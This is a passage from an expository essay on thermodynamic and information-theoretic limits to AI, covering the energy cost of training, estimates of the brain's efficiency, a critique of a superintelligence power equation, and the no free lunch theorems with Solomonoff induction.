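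That storage capacity allows a comparison with Landauer's bound that doesn't depend on any stream. Training the larger Pythia took $7.3 \times 10^9$ joules, and the model can't have learned more than $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so it used at least 0.45 joules for each bit, about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ times the bound. The true gap is probably larger, since the weights are unlikely to be full of useful information.

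The gap is the product of two factors. The first is the energy per FLOP, which at the assumed efficiency is $4 \times 10^{-12}$ joules, about $1.4 \times 10^9$ times the minimum for erasing one bit. The second is the number of FLOP that training performed for each bit the weights could hold, about $10^{11}$. Better chips can reduce only the first factor. The second depends on the learning method, and the thermodynamic bounds set no minimum for it. They therefore don't determine whether a better method could remove most of those eleven orders of magnitude or hardly any.

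Even with such a large gap, further progress may take a lot of energy. In language models, the error typically falls as a power of training compute, $\ell(C) = \ell_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$, and Takahashi and Hayashi calculate that the bits gained from each extra joule fall as $C^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, making a training run ten times as large reduces the bits gained from its last joule by a factor of about 13. They attribute these diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering, since physical limits are too far away to cause them.

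### A network made of springs

All these figures assume a digital computer that performs each multiplication as a separate step. In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) asks how little energy a neural network would need if a physical object did the calculation by settling into a stable shape. He describes each neuron as a movable part attached by a spring to a position set by the previous layer. When every neuron is at that position, all the springs are slack and the last layer gives the network's output.

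Slowly changing the input moves the network from one slack state to another. Tkachenko proves that all these states have the same free energy, whatever the input or the weights, so slow inference (running a trained network to get an answer) needs no work. Landauer's bound doesn't apply because nothing is erased. A digital bit has two stable states and stays in one until something forces it out, but the spring network has only one resting state for each input and follows that state as the input changes.

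Training, by contrast, holds both the input and the correct output in place, so the springs between them can't all go slack. The remaining strain is the network's error, and the weights drift in whichever direction reduces it. The energy the springs lose becomes heat. Thermal noise also shakes each weight with about $k_B T$ of energy, so the strain energy has to fall by at least that much per weight for the learning to be distinguishable from the noise. Tkachenko concludes that writing each parameter takes a few $k_B T$ of energy, however slowly the training goes.

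At 300 kelvin, $k_B T$ is about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A minimum of two or three $k_B T$ per parameter comes to about $10^{-8}$ joules for a trillion parameters, enough to lift a millionth of a gram by one metre. Tkachenko estimates that current hardware uses about 0.1 joules per token to train a model with 671 billion parameters. Training that model on its 15 trillion tokens then takes about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ joules, or some 400 megawatt-hours, which is about $10^{20}$ times the minimum for a trillion parameters.

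Multiplying his other estimates by the number of tokens gives the energy that the same run would need under different assumptions:

| How the training run is done | Energy for the whole run (joules) |
|---|---|
| Current hardware | 10¹² |
| Digital arithmetic at Landauer's bound, erasing 16 bits per operation | 10⁵ |
| Spring network at its fastest useful speed | 10⁻¹ |
| Spring network, infinitely slow | 10⁻⁹ |

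The lowest figure is of little use to a forecaster because it assumes an infinitely slow training run. At a useful speed, the network has to be driven from one example to the next 15 trillion times, which takes about a hundred million times as much energy as writing the parameters.

A few $k_B T$ per parameter also produces very little learning. Tkachenko simulated a network with 1,510 parameters that learned to recognize handwritten digits, and fitted a curve to the best accuracy it reached for a given amount of heat. After he divides out the heat wasted when different examples pull the weights in different directions, the curve gives an accuracy of about 24% at $3\,k_B T$ per parameter, compared with 10% for guessing. To come within one percentage point of the curve's maximum of 91%, the network needs more than $50{,}000\,k_B T$ per parameter. If a network with a trillion parameters needed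 the same heat per parameter, the floor would rise to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ joules. That would still leave a gap of almost 16 orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 1,510 parameters to a trillion is little more than a guess.

The proof also leaves out attention, the operation most language models use to relate words to one another. It doesn't include the energy needed to hold the weights in place after training either. Tkachenko points out that a company can train a digital model once and copy it at negligible cost, but that a physically trained network has no equivalent.

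### Watts per intelligence

Bits learned are a poor guide to what a system can do. Takahashi and Hayashi propose a second measure for control, based on how many bits an agent's actions convey to its later observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes scores three bits, even if all eight are useless to it. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, measures performance instead, dividing a system's power consumption by its score on a list of weighted tasks.

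To get a physical minimum for this ratio, Perrier assumes that a system's score is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations it performs. Each operation releases at least Landauer's minimum heat, so reaching a given score must release some minimum amount of heat. He argues that planning merges many imagined futures and overwrites memories, which can't be undone without using energy. But he lists the assumption among the limitations of his work, and it is hard to defend as a general law because Bennett's reversible computer gives the same answers as an ordinary one with far fewer erasures, and Tkachenko's spring network can classify a digit without any erasures.

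Perrier (2026) has a more useful result in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, where he proves that each bit of prior knowledge a system contains about a class of problems can at most double its speed on that class. The proof assumes a kind of search in which every missing bit doubles the work, so the doubling comes partly from that assumption. Writing those bits into the system takes energy only if they weren't already in its training data.

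Perrier's example is a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination means $2^{100}$ attempts. He calculates that this would take $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ joules, or 1,000 terawatt-hours, on hardware that uses a billion times as much energy as Landauer's bound. But the solutions to every puzzle in the class form the same regular pattern of only $2^{10}$ combinations, and a solver that knows the pattern needs about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ joules. Eleven suitable solutions are enough to work out the pattern. A solver trained on five lacks about 600 bits, and Perrier calculates that installing them would take at least $2 \times 10^{-9}$ joules.

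So a few hundred bits can reduce the energy needed by 27 orders of magnitude without violating any thermodynamic law. But the $2 \times 10^{-9}$ joules is only the minimum for writing the bits down, and doesn't include the computation needed to find the pattern. In principle, the solver could find it without any more data, because each puzzle already determines its own solutions.

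## The human brain's 20 watts as a yardstick

The human brain is the one undisputed example of general intelligence, and it runs on 10 to 20 watts, roughly the power of an LED light bulb. Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from that figure. If the brain uses far more energy than physics requires, engineers may eventually get much more thinking out of the same 20 watts. If it is already about as efficient as a computer can be, a machine that outthinks people will need more power than the brain does, by one estimate far more than any country can generate.

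### Ten times the minimum, or half a million

In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the reasoning in the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes. As a spike travels, thousands of ions flow through the membrane of each stretch of nerve fibre, and the cell must then pump them back. Yudkowsky considers this a lot of irreversible work for very little information.

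Cannell thinks the true factor is closer to ten. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he compares the brain with the best possible conventional computer, one that turns all of a bit's energy into heat whenever it overwrites the bit. His estimate depends on how much energy such a computer needs for reliable bits, wires and synapses (the junctions between neurons).

Heat can randomly flip a bit, but this happens less often when more energy holds the bit in place. On Cannell's figures, a bit held by 0.1 electronvolts fails about one time in a hundred, so he allows about 1 electronvolt ($1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ joules) for a dependable bit. This is about 56 times Landauer's bound at 300 kelvin.

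He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts the full energy for a bit again at every tile. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which he says matches real wires on chips well. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying around 10 bits per second, so reliable signalling would need at least one watt.

Cannell treats a synapse as an analog multiplier whose output is the number of ions that cross. A count of $N$ random events fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes about $256^2$, or 65,000, ions. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and estimates that all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt. For him, this precision requires the ions that look redundant to Yudkowsky. He estimates that wires and synapses together need one or two watts, and that the brain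 actually uses about ten.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, points out that storing a bit reliably takes energy but doesn't have to waste it. A paper by Michael Frank, which Cannell cites, explains that a computer can recover part of the energy when it erases the bit. Only $k_B T \ln 2$ must become heat, however reliable the bit. Cannell replies that Frank is describing hypothetical reversible machines, and that this minimum applies only to erasures that take forever or fail half the time.

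The 2012 bead experiment gives each of them some support. The slowest erasures released far less heat than the energy needed to cross the barrier that held the bead, so most of that energy was not wasted. But those erasures took thirty seconds, and a neuron can fire up to about a thousand times a second.

On synapses, the critic argues that no law of physics requires analog arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally erases at most 16 bits, which needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog synapse. Cannell answers that this ignores what a working multiplier requires. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) cites about 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit digital multiplier. At 1 electronvolt each, they would use about 3,000 electronvolts before counting the wiring, so digital multiplication would save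 little energy unless the circuit stopped discarding its intermediate bits.

The wiring estimate is the weakest of the three. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and the critic's example is a full hard drive coasting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell agrees that light can carry signals without this loss, but says optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that dominate a chip, and that superconducting wires are even less practical. One commenter cites a Berkeley design study for optical links at about 6,000 electronvolts per bit, which would use less energy than Cannell's wires over distances of more than 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guesses that replacing every wire longer than 100 micrometres might halve the energy used for wiring. In a later contest to check his work, another participant calculated the losses of an ordinary coaxial cable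 and found them lower than the minimum in his tile model, so the model is at best a rule of thumb for very thin wires.

Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when that is what he means. Most of the numerical disagreement disappears once the limit is specified. Suppose the brain performs $10^{15}$ multiplications a second. At 0.32 electronvolts each, they would need $5 \times 10^{-5}$ watts. A 20-watt brain uses about 400,000 times that, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. At Cannell's 6,000 electronvolts each, they would need about one watt, and the gap shrinks to a factor of twenty. Yudkowsky is roughly right about the physics, and Cannell may be roughly right about the kind of computer people know how to build.

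### Why the wattage may not matter much

Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency because it affects how fast AI could progress. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could keep improving for decades after machines matched it, and an AI that designed chips might make those improvements much sooner. If the brain is near the limits, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time machines match it. He therefore expects progress to be fast but continuous, rather than a single machine suddenly pulling far ahead.

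Using the brain's 20 watts as a yardstick assumes that thinking per joule is what matters. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* notes that birds fly very efficiently for the calories they eat, but planes burn cheap fuel and arrive sooner. The brain's power budget reflects how much food our ancestors could find, whereas a computer's owner can buy more electricity.

Cannell's own numbers strengthen the objection. He estimates that about 1,000 GPUs of the 2021 generation could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at once on about one megawatt. A single GPU could do the arithmetic for one brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so the copies have to share the GPUs. Each copy would draw one kilowatt, a hundred times as much as a brain on his figures, and he estimates that its power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year. If an employer could get a competent worker for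 that amount, the inefficiency would hardly matter. Cannell accepts that energy probably won't be a tight economic constraint on early AGI, though he expects the world's power supply to limit how many copies can run (eight billion would draw eight terawatts).

Running faster also takes more power. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine would draw about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the brain's speed and about 10 megawatts at a million times. He says the faster machine would be hotter than the surface of the Sun if it were packed into the volume of a skull. Spreading it through a building would solve the heat problem, but its signals would have to travel much further. Its electricity demand does not rule it out, since 10 megawatts is only a tenth of the power of the 40,000-GPU site that NVIDIA specifies.

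### Landauer's bound as a ceiling on the brain

In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain at the tasks it performs, given the right software. One of his methods uses Landauer's bound to set an upper limit on that number.

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing a bit releases at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain that spent all its 20 watts on this could erase at most

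$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second.}$$

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, put the figure at $1.6 \times 10^{22}$, but he used $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules for the bound at body temperature, which is less than half its actual value.

Converting erasures to FLOP requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary computer erases at least eight bits when it combines two 8-bit numbers into one, so 20 watts could power at most $9 \times 10^{20}$ such operations a second. Counting the intermediate values inside an efficient digital multiplier raises the erasure to about 512 bits per operation and lowers the maximum to about $10^{19}$ operations a second.

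Strictly, none of this limits the brain, because the brain may not compute with anything like FLOP. Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing how many bricks a bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an older bridge nearby, which doesn't work if the old bridge is steel. Frank told him that some processes in the brain may be nearly reversible and still contribute to its computation.

Most of the experts Carlsmith cites on this question nevertheless thought the ceiling was several orders of magnitude too high. Some argued that algorithms for useful computation tend to erase a lot of bits. Carlsmith finds this less convincing than arguments about how much energy the brain's hardware actually dissipates, because any program can in theory run reversibly.

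By his figures, between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Dividing 20 watts by that rate gives roughly $2 \times 10^{-14}$ to $2 \times 10^{-12}$ joules per arrival, or 7 million to 700 million times Landauer's bound. Even one molecule of ATP, the chemical that powers the cell, releases about $20\,k_B T$, nearly thirty times the bound. The ceiling assumes that the brain uses all its energy on erasures at Landauer's bound, but real neurons are far less efficient.

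Carlsmith gets lower and more useful estimates by considering the computation done by the brain's parts. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at a synapse, including learning, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second for the whole brain. The computation needed to decide when each of $10^{11}$ neurons should fire falls in the same range. He thinks $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough for the task, and gives less than a 10% chance that it needs more than $10^{21}$.

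His other approach, the functional method, scales up from a task that software already does. A small image classifier uses about $10^9$ FLOP per picture. People can classify ten pictures a second, which would take the classifier $10^{10}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith's middle case allows a hundred times more computation to match human performance fully, and supposes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. That gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP per second for the brain. His low case gives $10^{13}$ and his high case about $3 \times 10^{17}$. He warns that several of these inputs are close to invented, and that it may not make sense to ask what share of the cortex an image classifier replaces.

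### An equation for the power of a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far gloomier answer. They conclude that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need between $9.7 \times 10^{14}$ and $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ watts. The upper figure is about 2% of the Sun's output. Their equation is

$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s,$$

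where $E_{\text{brain}}$ is the power of one brain, 12 watts. The factor $f$ is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same thinking, $G$ is the number of people the machine has to match, and $s$ is how far it has to surpass them.

They set $s$ at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and a superintelligence should stand to people roughly as people stand to apes. For $G$ they use either 1 or the world's 8 billion people, on the argument that human achievements come from groups. Neither choice matters nearly as much as $f$, which they take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail:

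1. The project's computer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate a circuit of 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts.
2. They divide this by the brain's 12 watts and report a ratio of $9 \times 10^8$.
3. The simulation took more than eight hours to cover one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times too slowly. Multiplying by $3 \times 10^4$ gives $f = 2.7 \times 10^{13}$.

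The division in the second step is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives $2.25 \times 10^8$, a quarter of the published ratio (which would be right for a brain that used 3 watts). The result can be checked against the paper's own estimate that simulating one second of human thought takes $7.7 \times 10^{13}$ joules. A real brain uses 12 joules in that second, so $f$ should be about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$. Correcting the error lowers the range to between $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ and $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ watts. The lower end is still about 200 times the generating capacity of the United States, so the paper's case that superintelligence is infeasible could fail only if its premise is wrong.

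### Must a machine do the same computation?

Stiefel and Coggan assume that a machine as intelligent as a person must carry out as much computation as a detailed simulation of a person's brain. They accept that the machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They argue that a single neuron transforms its inputs in complicated ways, and that the simplified neurons of most artificial networks "will certainly not suffice". They think their figure is, if anything, too low, because the simulation leaves out many processes inside cells that may carry information. They allow that a less literal imitation might reduce the power requirement by a factor of a thousand, which would still leave it hopelessly high.

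Landauer's bound gives a reason to doubt this. Blue Brain simulated 10 million neurons on hardware capable of about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Scaled up to a whole human brain in real time, that becomes about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP per second. A brain on 12 watts can erase at most $4 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. The simulation would therefore perform up to a hundred operations for every bit the brain could erase, and each operation would erase several bits. Even if the processors reached only a few per cent of their peak rate, the brain could not be doing that much conventional computation. It might do so with reversible steps, but Stiefel and Coggan themselves think reversible computing is unlikely to work at the speeds a superintelligence would need.

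The extra operations come from using one kind of physical system to imitate another. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor would take vastly more arithmetic than the sums on its display, but this wouldn't mean that addition itself requires that many operations. The same overhead appears when a brain does a computer's task. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer needs one FLOP.

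Stiefel and Coggan compare intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But this comparison undermines their argument, because the work depends on the cart and the road, and the car doesn't have to simulate the ox's muscles. To apply the same reasoning to thought, they would need to know the minimum computation the task requires, and simulating one particular brain doesn't establish that minimum.

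They also do not count successes in limited domains, such as solving a maze or writing text, as evidence against the premise. This is reasonable for a maze. But a machine could take over one kind of human work after another on modest hardware, and by this rule they would have to exclude each success as limited to one domain.

A more moderate argument for high estimates comes from a 2020 study that Carlsmith cites. In it, an artificial network needed about $10^{10}$ FLOP per second to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one neuron. If every neuron needed that much, the brain would need about $10^{21}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith suspects that such networks are larger than necessary, but he can't rule out the figure.

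### The equation with other inputs

Using Carlsmith's estimates instead of the simulation changes the answer enormously. The table still uses Stiefel and Coggan's factor of three, along with a Rubin GPU's peak efficiency for 16-bit numbers, $1.7 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule.

| Computation needed for one brain | To surpass one person (watts) | To surpass 8 billion people (watts) |
|---|---|---|
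| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Stiefel and Coggan, division corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more) | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (functional method, high) | 5 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (functional method, low end of the middle case) | 1,800 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (functional method, low) | 18 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

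At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, the machine that surpasses one person draws 1.8 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Chips running trained models often reach less than 10% of their peak speed, so 18 kilowatts or more may be realistic. Carlsmith's estimates also assume that memory and communication keep up with the arithmetic. Even 18 kilowatts differs from the published figure by about ten orders of magnitude.

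In the right-hand column, which assumes $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, outdoing all of humanity would take 14 terawatts even at peak efficiency, some twelve times the generating capacity of the United States. So Stiefel and Coggan have a point if a superintelligence has to equal 8 billion separate minds. That requirement seems unnecessary, because most of those people are not working on the problems a superintelligence would be built to solve, and they duplicate much of one another's thinking. With the same factor of three, a machine that matched a million researchers would need about 1.8 gigawatts.

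The 100-megawatt Rubin site, a fair example of what companies can build in 2026, falls between these extremes. Supplying the lowest power that Stiefel and Coggan published would take nearly ten million such sites. Neuroscience hasn't settled how many FLOP per second a brain needs. If it needs $10^{15}$, one site has enough peak 16-bit arithmetic for about 160,000 brains, or 16,000 at a tenth of the peak. If it needs $10^{21}$, the whole site could run only one brain, at about a sixth of normal speed. Electricity for a single human-level machine is a serious obstacle only near the top of Carlsmith's range.

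### What the 20 watts leave out

A mature brain uses 20 watts, but it takes a childhood to develop. Over twenty years, the brain alone consumes about $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ joules, or 3.5 megawatt-hours. Tkachenko's estimates imply that training a language model with 671 billion parameters takes about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ joules, around 120 times as much. This comparison understates the energy needed to raise a child, who also needs a body, parents and teachers. It also ignores that a company can copy a trained model, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

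The evolution that preceded any childhood took the energy of an immense number of animal lives over hundreds of millions of years. A child inherits the result in its genome using almost no energy. AI developers don't have that inheritance in a form they can run on a chip, so they have to find their own learning methods.

Human-level thought runs on 20 watts in a brain already shaped by evolution and upbringing, so no law of physics can require the gigawatts in Stiefel and Coggan's equation.

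## No free lunch theorems: why a learner needs assumptions

A brain shaped by evolution and upbringing comes with assumptions about the world. The *no free lunch theorems* show that a learner without any assumptions could do no better than guess about anything it hadn't already seen, however much energy or computing power it had. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, for machine learning, in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready published a version for search. Some writers have used the theorems to argue that general intelligence is impossible.

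### Three mushrooms

A forager finds three mushrooms, each either safe or poisonous. There are eight possible ways to label them, which we assume are equally likely. A friend tests the first two and finds that the first is safe and the second is poisonous. Only two labellings fit this result. The third mushroom is safe in one and poisonous in the other, so any guess the forager makes about it has a one-half chance of being right.

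The same holds for the other three reports the friend could make. Any rule that uses the two known labels to guess the third is therefore right half the time on average, whether the rule is "same as the last one", "opposite of the last one" or a neural network with a trillion weights. The two known labels have zero bits of mutual information with the third, and by the data processing inequality no amount of computation can raise that.

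Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs and labels. Let $d$ be the training data and $\Phi$ a learner's average error on inputs outside it. If all labellings are equally likely, then for any two learning algorithms $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B).$$

The theorem holds for the usual ways of scoring errors, but not for all of them. Only errors on unseen inputs count, because otherwise a learner that memorized its data would have an advantage.

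A search algorithm tries one option after another to find the best, as an engineer might test wing shapes for the lowest drag. Wolpert and Macready proved that if you add up an algorithm's performance over every possible function from options to values, the total

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, A)$$

is the same for every algorithm $A$. Here $m$ is the number of options tried, $\Phi$ is now any measure of how good the values found are, and repeats don't count. The reason is the same as with the mushrooms. If all functions are equally likely, the values found so far are no guide to the value of an untried option, so it makes no difference which one the engineer tries next. An algorithm that always heads downhill finds low points no more often, on average, than one that always heads uphill.

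Researchers usually choose between learning methods by holding back part of the data, testing each method on it, and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the one that does worst gives equally good predictions when averaged over all possible labellings. Almost nobody would choose a method that way, but according to Wolpert nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that justifies the usual practice.

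### From the theorems to general intelligence

The argument against general intelligence has three steps:

1. A truly general intelligence would do better than chance on every kind of problem.
2. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than chance.
3. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others, so no learner is truly general.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses this reasoning against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks can come up and how often. Both are right if "general" means covering every logically possible problem. But people aren't general in that sense, and AGI is defined by the work people do, so it doesn't have to be either. *AI Must Embrace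 Specialization* calls imitating humans "far too limited a goal", and it doesn't claim that machines will fall short of them.

AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, answers the argument by pointing out that AGI only has to work in one universe. The problems it does badly on may be pure noise or puzzles built to fool it.

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), William Dembski, a mathematician who defends intelligent design, and Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, turned the theorems into a way to account for the information a search uses. They compare the chance $p$ that a blind search finds its target with the chance $q$ that the actual search finds it, and call $\log_2(q/p)$ the *active information*. In the game with 32 cards, a player with a single guess has $p = 1/32$. If a friend has revealed the suit, $q = 1/8$ and the active information is two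 bits, which is the amount the friend supplied. Dembski and Marks hold that every successful search, including those run by computer programs that imitate evolution, only uses information that someone has already put in.

*The Search for a Search* (2010) argues that looking for a better method of search doesn't help. Suppose a player has one guess to find a target among 32 cards, and picks a strategy at random, where a strategy is any way of spreading the probability of the guess over the cards. By symmetry, the average strategy finds the target with probability 1/32. At most a quarter of the strategies can then succeed with probability 1/8 or more, since otherwise the average would be above 1/32. Picking one of these at random therefore takes at least two bits of luck, and the gain from raising the probability of success from 1/32 to 1/8 is also two bits.

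In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström had already criticized Dembski's earlier use of the theorems against evolution. If every assignment of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as dangerous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Real organisms routinely survive small mutations because similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Häggström argues that a uniform distribution is a claim about the world that needs evidence like any other, and that the evidence here is against it.

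Dembski and Marks's arithmetic is correct. But a search can gain its two bits from a regularity in nature without anyone having put them there. Choosing strategies uniformly at random also makes the assumption Häggström objects to, this time about strategies.

### The world is not a uniform draw

Häggström's reply applies to learning as well as to search. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that if every history of the sky's colour were equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be just as likely to be green as blue. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats intelligence as adapted to worlds with regularities.

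Wolpert agrees that the theorems give no reason to believe problems are uniformly distributed, but he warns that rejecting a uniform distribution doesn't tell anyone which learner to use. He proves a second theorem that averages over all possible distributions of problems instead of over the problems themselves, and again every search algorithm performs equally well on average. An algorithm does well only when it suits the problems that come up, so choosing one requires an assumption about which regularities those problems will have.

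Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how hard that is with a function on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner sees that the function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. What does it do to 0? About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and each of the 19 possible answers has equally many functions behind it. Most people would guess $f(x) = x$ and answer 0. But

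$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits just as well and gives 9. It looks like a formula someone rigged to match the data, but the three data points alone give no reason to reject it.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past problems alone can't teach a learner which functions to expect. The same counting applies when each past problem is treated as a single data point and the next problem as the unseen one. In their toy version of natural selection, each creature's genes encode a random function, and a creature survives a day only if its function gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days, the survivors have answered all three inputs correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the same rate as chance. So evolution, the source of many human priors, must have started with some bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that it did, because simple molecular machinery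 forms more easily than complicated machinery.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

The preference for simple explanations is known as Occam's razor. To make it precise, mathematicians use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. If $U$ is a general-purpose computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, the complexity of a string $x$ is

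$$C(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million 1s has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No program can compute $C(x)$ for every string $x$, although compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity.

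Simple strings are rare. There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, so at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all $n$-bit strings can be produced by one. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform average with one in which each program of $\ell$ bits adds $2^{-\ell}$ to the weight of the labelling it produces. They prove that some algorithm has an expected error below one half if it has seen all but a fixed number of the yes-or-no labels and the total number of inputs is large enough. If every label so far is "yes", the labelling that continues with "yes" has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed amount as the number of inputs grows. The program for a labelling with a "no" among the last few must include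 the position of the exception, so the weight of that labelling shrinks towards zero. "Yes" is then the better guess, and in all other cases the learner can keep its expected error at or below one half.

This is enough to refute the claim that no algorithm can beat chance on average, but Lattimore and Hutter themselves call it "extremely weak". They get a more useful result for a learner that always picks the simplest labelling that fits its data. If the true labelling has complexity $K$ and the learner sees a small, randomly chosen fraction $\theta$ of $n$ labels, its error rate on the rest is at most about

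$$\frac{2K}{\theta n}.$$

If the complexity is 500 bits, there are a million inputs and the learner has seen a tenth of the labels, the error is at most about 1%, or 1.5% with the constants that this short form leaves out. But the learner needs a varied sample. If each of the sixteen four-digit binary numbers is labelled with its first digit, and the learner sees only the eight that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight.

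Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have merely assumed a different prior, which is consistent with his theorems. Lattimore and Hutter admit that simplicity is a bias, but call it universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. However, simplicity depends on the language of description. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives short codes to whatever is likely under that prior. For example, the rigged formula above would be simple in a language that had a one-letter name for it.

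### Solomonoff's limit on total error

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor based on the same weights. *Solomonoff induction* gives every possible program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, and drops any program whose output contradicts the data. It then predicts whichever next digit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

Suppose that a program of $K$ bits generates the true sequence. It starts with weight $2^{-K}$ and keeps it, because it never contradicts the data. The total weight starts at no more than 1. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, at least half the remaining weight belongs to programs that don't produce the right digit, and that weight is removed. After $m$ mistakes, at most $2^{-m}$ is left. This remainder includes the true program's $2^{-K}$, so $m$ can't exceed $K$. If the program is 1,000 bits long, for example, the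 predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

Solomonoff also proved a version for sources that involve chance. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that digit $t$ is a 1, given the digits before it, and let $M_t$ be the probability that the predictor assigns. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The total expected error is finite, and the limit on it depends only on how complex the source is.

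Lattimore and Hutter note that the bound doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. The predictor is also impossible to build, since no program can always tell whether another program will ever produce its next digit. So the bound shows how little data could be enough for a learner with unlimited computation, but not how much computation a real learner needs to come close to that performance.

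A specialized method can also beat the ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, by a wide margin if it starts with background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure program length for a machine that already has access to everything the learner knows. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough to specify it for someone who has memorized the play. They prove that, under this measure, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This result is similar to Dembski and Marks's claim about search, except that here the information can come from anywhere, including earlier observations.

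### One preference for many kinds of data

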